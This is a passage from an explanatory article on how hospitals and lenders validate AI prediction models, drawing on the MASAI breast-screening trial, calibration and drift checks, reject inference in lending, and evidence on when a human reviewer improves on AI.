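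The types of cancer suggest that both happened. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. It also had 100 low-grade invasive cancers compared with 67, although the two groups had the same number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. Only later screening rounds and death rates can show how much the extra detection helped.

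The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. AI support raised detection by about 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it, but the difference could be due to chance.

The trial included only Swedish women, one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Radiologists using AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 found without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. England has since started a larger trial, due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

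### Local validation and subgroups

A hospital that buys the same software still has to check whether it works on its own patients. It can start by running the software with the output hidden from doctors and comparing the predictions with later diagnoses. This protects patients during the test, but it doesn't show how doctors will respond to the output.

A small hospital may not have enough cancer cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. Among 2,000 screened women, about 12 will have cancer. If the model finds 10 of the 12, its sensitivity is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 98%. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points, the hospital would need about 246 cancers, or 41,000 screened women. It would do better to pool results with hospitals that have similar patients and equipment.

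The hospital also needs separate results for different groups of patients. Suppose it scans 90% of its patients on a new machine and 10% on an old one, 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model and the doctors raise the same number of false alarms.

| Scanner | Patients with the disease | Found by doctors alone | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 900 | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| Old | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
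| Both | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 860 (86%) |

If the hospital replaced the doctors' judgement with the model's, it would find 60 more cases overall but 30 fewer among patients scanned on the old machine. Using the model only for scans from the new machine, and doctors for the rest, would bring the total to 890 cases, more than either would find alone.

A small test could easily miss this problem. If the test included only 10 sick patients from the old machine and the model found five, the confidence interval would run from 19% to 81%, which includes the doctors' 80%. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

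The hospital can also solve this problem by using different models for different scanners. A US lender could not lawfully use different models for applicants of different races, so it would have to improve the model for everyone or stop using it.

### Calibration and change over time

Even a model that ranks patients well can give misleading probabilities at a new hospital. Suppose 10% of patients in the developer's data had a disease, and a score of 30% meant a 30% risk. A hospital then uses the model, but only 2% of its patients have the disease. If the disease looks the same in both places, a score of 30% now means a risk of about 7%. If doctors treat anyone scoring above 10%, they will treat some patients whose real risk is below that threshold. The AUC would not reveal this, so the hospital has to compare scores with outcomes, especially near the threshold, and adjust the scores.

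Accuracy can also fall after a successful test, for example if the hospital replaces a scanner, starts to see different patients or installs a software update. Missed cancers may take two years to surface, so the hospital needs faster warning signs, such as a change in the distribution of scores. The developers of the MASAI software set it to give about a tenth of exams the top score of 10, but only 7.2% of exams in the trial received it. A hospital with that rate and 500 exams a week would expect about 36 top scores, so 60 in one week would be a good reason to investigate, though not proof that accuracy had fallen.

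An updated model also needs a new test. The MASAI results are for version 1.7.0 of the software, and a later version may do better or worse.

### Outcomes and unfamiliar cases

Hospitals sometimes monitor how often doctors agree with a model because this is easy to measure. But agreement rises both when the model improves and when doctors stop checking it. Diagnoses, repeat admissions and deaths are better evidence, although they too can mislead.

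Doctors usually order further tests only for patients whom the model or a colleague has flagged, so if the model clears a sick patient and nobody looks again, the hospital may record the result as correct. The hospital can estimate how often this happens by having a radiologist re-read a random sample of the cleared scans without seeing the model's score.

A useful prediction can also look wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose a model estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of death, and doctors respond with treatment that halves the risk. About 20 patients die instead of 40, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If its developers retrain it on these records, it may learn that such patients are fairly safe, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. The developers need to record the treatment as well as the outcome.

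Relying on an unexplained model also requires a way to flag cases unlike its training data. The model's confidence score is not enough, because it can be very high even for a kind of image that was absent from that data. The software can measure how far a new case lies from the training data, or run several models and flag cases where they give different answers. If a model makes 58 errors in 1,000 cases, including 20 in the 50 cases flagged as unusual, a hospital can avoid up to 20 of the 58 errors by having doctors review 5% of the cases.

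Referring a case to a doctor helps only if the doctor does better than the AI on such cases, as clinicians may have done with complex sepsis patients. In the MASAI trial, the software gave no score for 0.7% of exams in the AI group, and the protocol called for standard reading of any exam the AI had not processed. A system that always produced a score would have hidden those failures.

### Why lending models are harder to validate

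A lender that refuses all seasonal workers may never discover that its model wrongly rated them high-risk, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. Retraining the model on the lender's own loans doesn't help, since none of those loans went to seasonal workers.

The lender can test the model by approving a few refused applicants at random. In the earlier example with boosted trees, the lender refused 2,000 people, of whom 495 would have defaulted. If it lent to 100 of them, about 25 would default, losing the lender $150,000, and 75 would repay, earning it $60,000. The test would cost about $90,000, or 3% of the lender's profit, and would put the default rate among refused applicants between 17% and 35%. It would also leave about 25 people with debts they could not repay. A hospital can re-read a cleared scan without causing such losses or debts.

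Economic conditions also make lending models hard to test. A lender may have records of a million loans but only one or two recessions. Borrowers who lose their jobs in the same recession are not independent tests of the model, whereas cancer cases in different women are almost independent. Lenders also have to wait for outcomes, so one that tests a model on three-year loans in 2026 has to use borrowers from 2023 or before. If it expects 5% of 8,000 loans to default and 8% do, it has 240 more defaults than expected, even if the model still ranks borrowers correctly.

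Borrowers, unlike tumours, can also change their behaviour in response to the model. They can reduce the real risk by paying off a debt, or improve only their score by moving the debt to a lender that does not report it. The more borrowers move debt this way, the less recorded debt predicts default. Specific reasons for a refusal can teach people both responses, so explanations have a drawback in lending that they rarely have in medicine. Investment models face a similar problem, because a profitable pattern tends to disappear once enough traders act on it.

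For these reasons, a lender should trust a model's good results on historical data less than a hospital would, and should keep testing the model on new loans. It should also limit how much it lends based on the predictions of a model that has not been used during a downturn.

### Whether a human check adds anything

Organizations often respond to weak evidence by adding a human reviewer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to do better than either people or AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

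The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since become much more accurate at many tasks, so a reviewer is now more likely to lower accuracy. Reviewers still succeeded in some later studies, such as on three of Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets and in microlending when evaluators had rich information about borrowers. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still help by being more accurate on the cases they change, as the override identity shows.

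In the MASAI trial, the radiologists' judgment greatly affected which women were recalled. They were told to recall women whose exams were in the highest-risk group, about 1.2% of exams, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. If the hospitals had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have made 3,800 recalls, including at least 3,462 false alarms, more than four times as many false alarms as there actually were.

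The trial does not prove that radiologists with AI are better than AI alone, because it had no AI-only group, and a hospital using only AI would choose a higher threshold. According to the medical news outlet AJMC, the trial's lead author said it does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read each exam.

### When to automate, ask for an independent opinion or decline the model

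A hospital or lender has a good case for automating a decision if the model has improved outcomes in a local test, reviewers do no better than the model when they disagree with it, and the institution can find and correct errors. The decision can be small. In the MASAI trial, AI chose whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, which saved almost half of the readings while leaving the diagnosis to radiologists. A lender might automatically approve small loans to applicants well above its threshold, since a wrong approval costs little and the applicant has nothing to appeal. Automated refusals need stronger safeguards because the lender may never learn which refused applicants would have repaid.

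A score that led straight to surgery would need much more support, but a lower standard may be enough when a score only leads to a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an extra MRI scan. The doctors did not need to know why the AI had rated a woman as high-risk, because the MRI could show whether she had a tumour.

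Having a person judge a case before seeing the model's output makes sense when the two are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist who has not seen its output finds 15 of the 20 it missed, so together they miss five. If seeing the model's negative result first makes the radiologist dismiss six of those 15, they miss 11.

The radiologist should not then have to settle the disagreement alone, because people tend to keep their first answer, as the knee MRI readers did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a better arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and a high AI score sent the exam to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This takes more work than MASAI's procedure, so it suits decisions where a missed case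 would be serious and a second opinion is feasible. In lending, an officer who has visited a business could record a judgement before seeing the AI score, and a colleague could review cases where the judgement and the score differ widely.

A hospital or lender should decline a model that predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness, however accurate it is. It should also decline a model that it can't test on its own patients or borrowers if mistakes would be serious and hard to reverse. If an interpretable model does equally well in the same test, accuracy doesn't justify choosing the opaque one. If the law or fairness requires true reasons for a refusal, a lender that can't get them from its model should not use the model to refuse people, even if its predictions are excellent.
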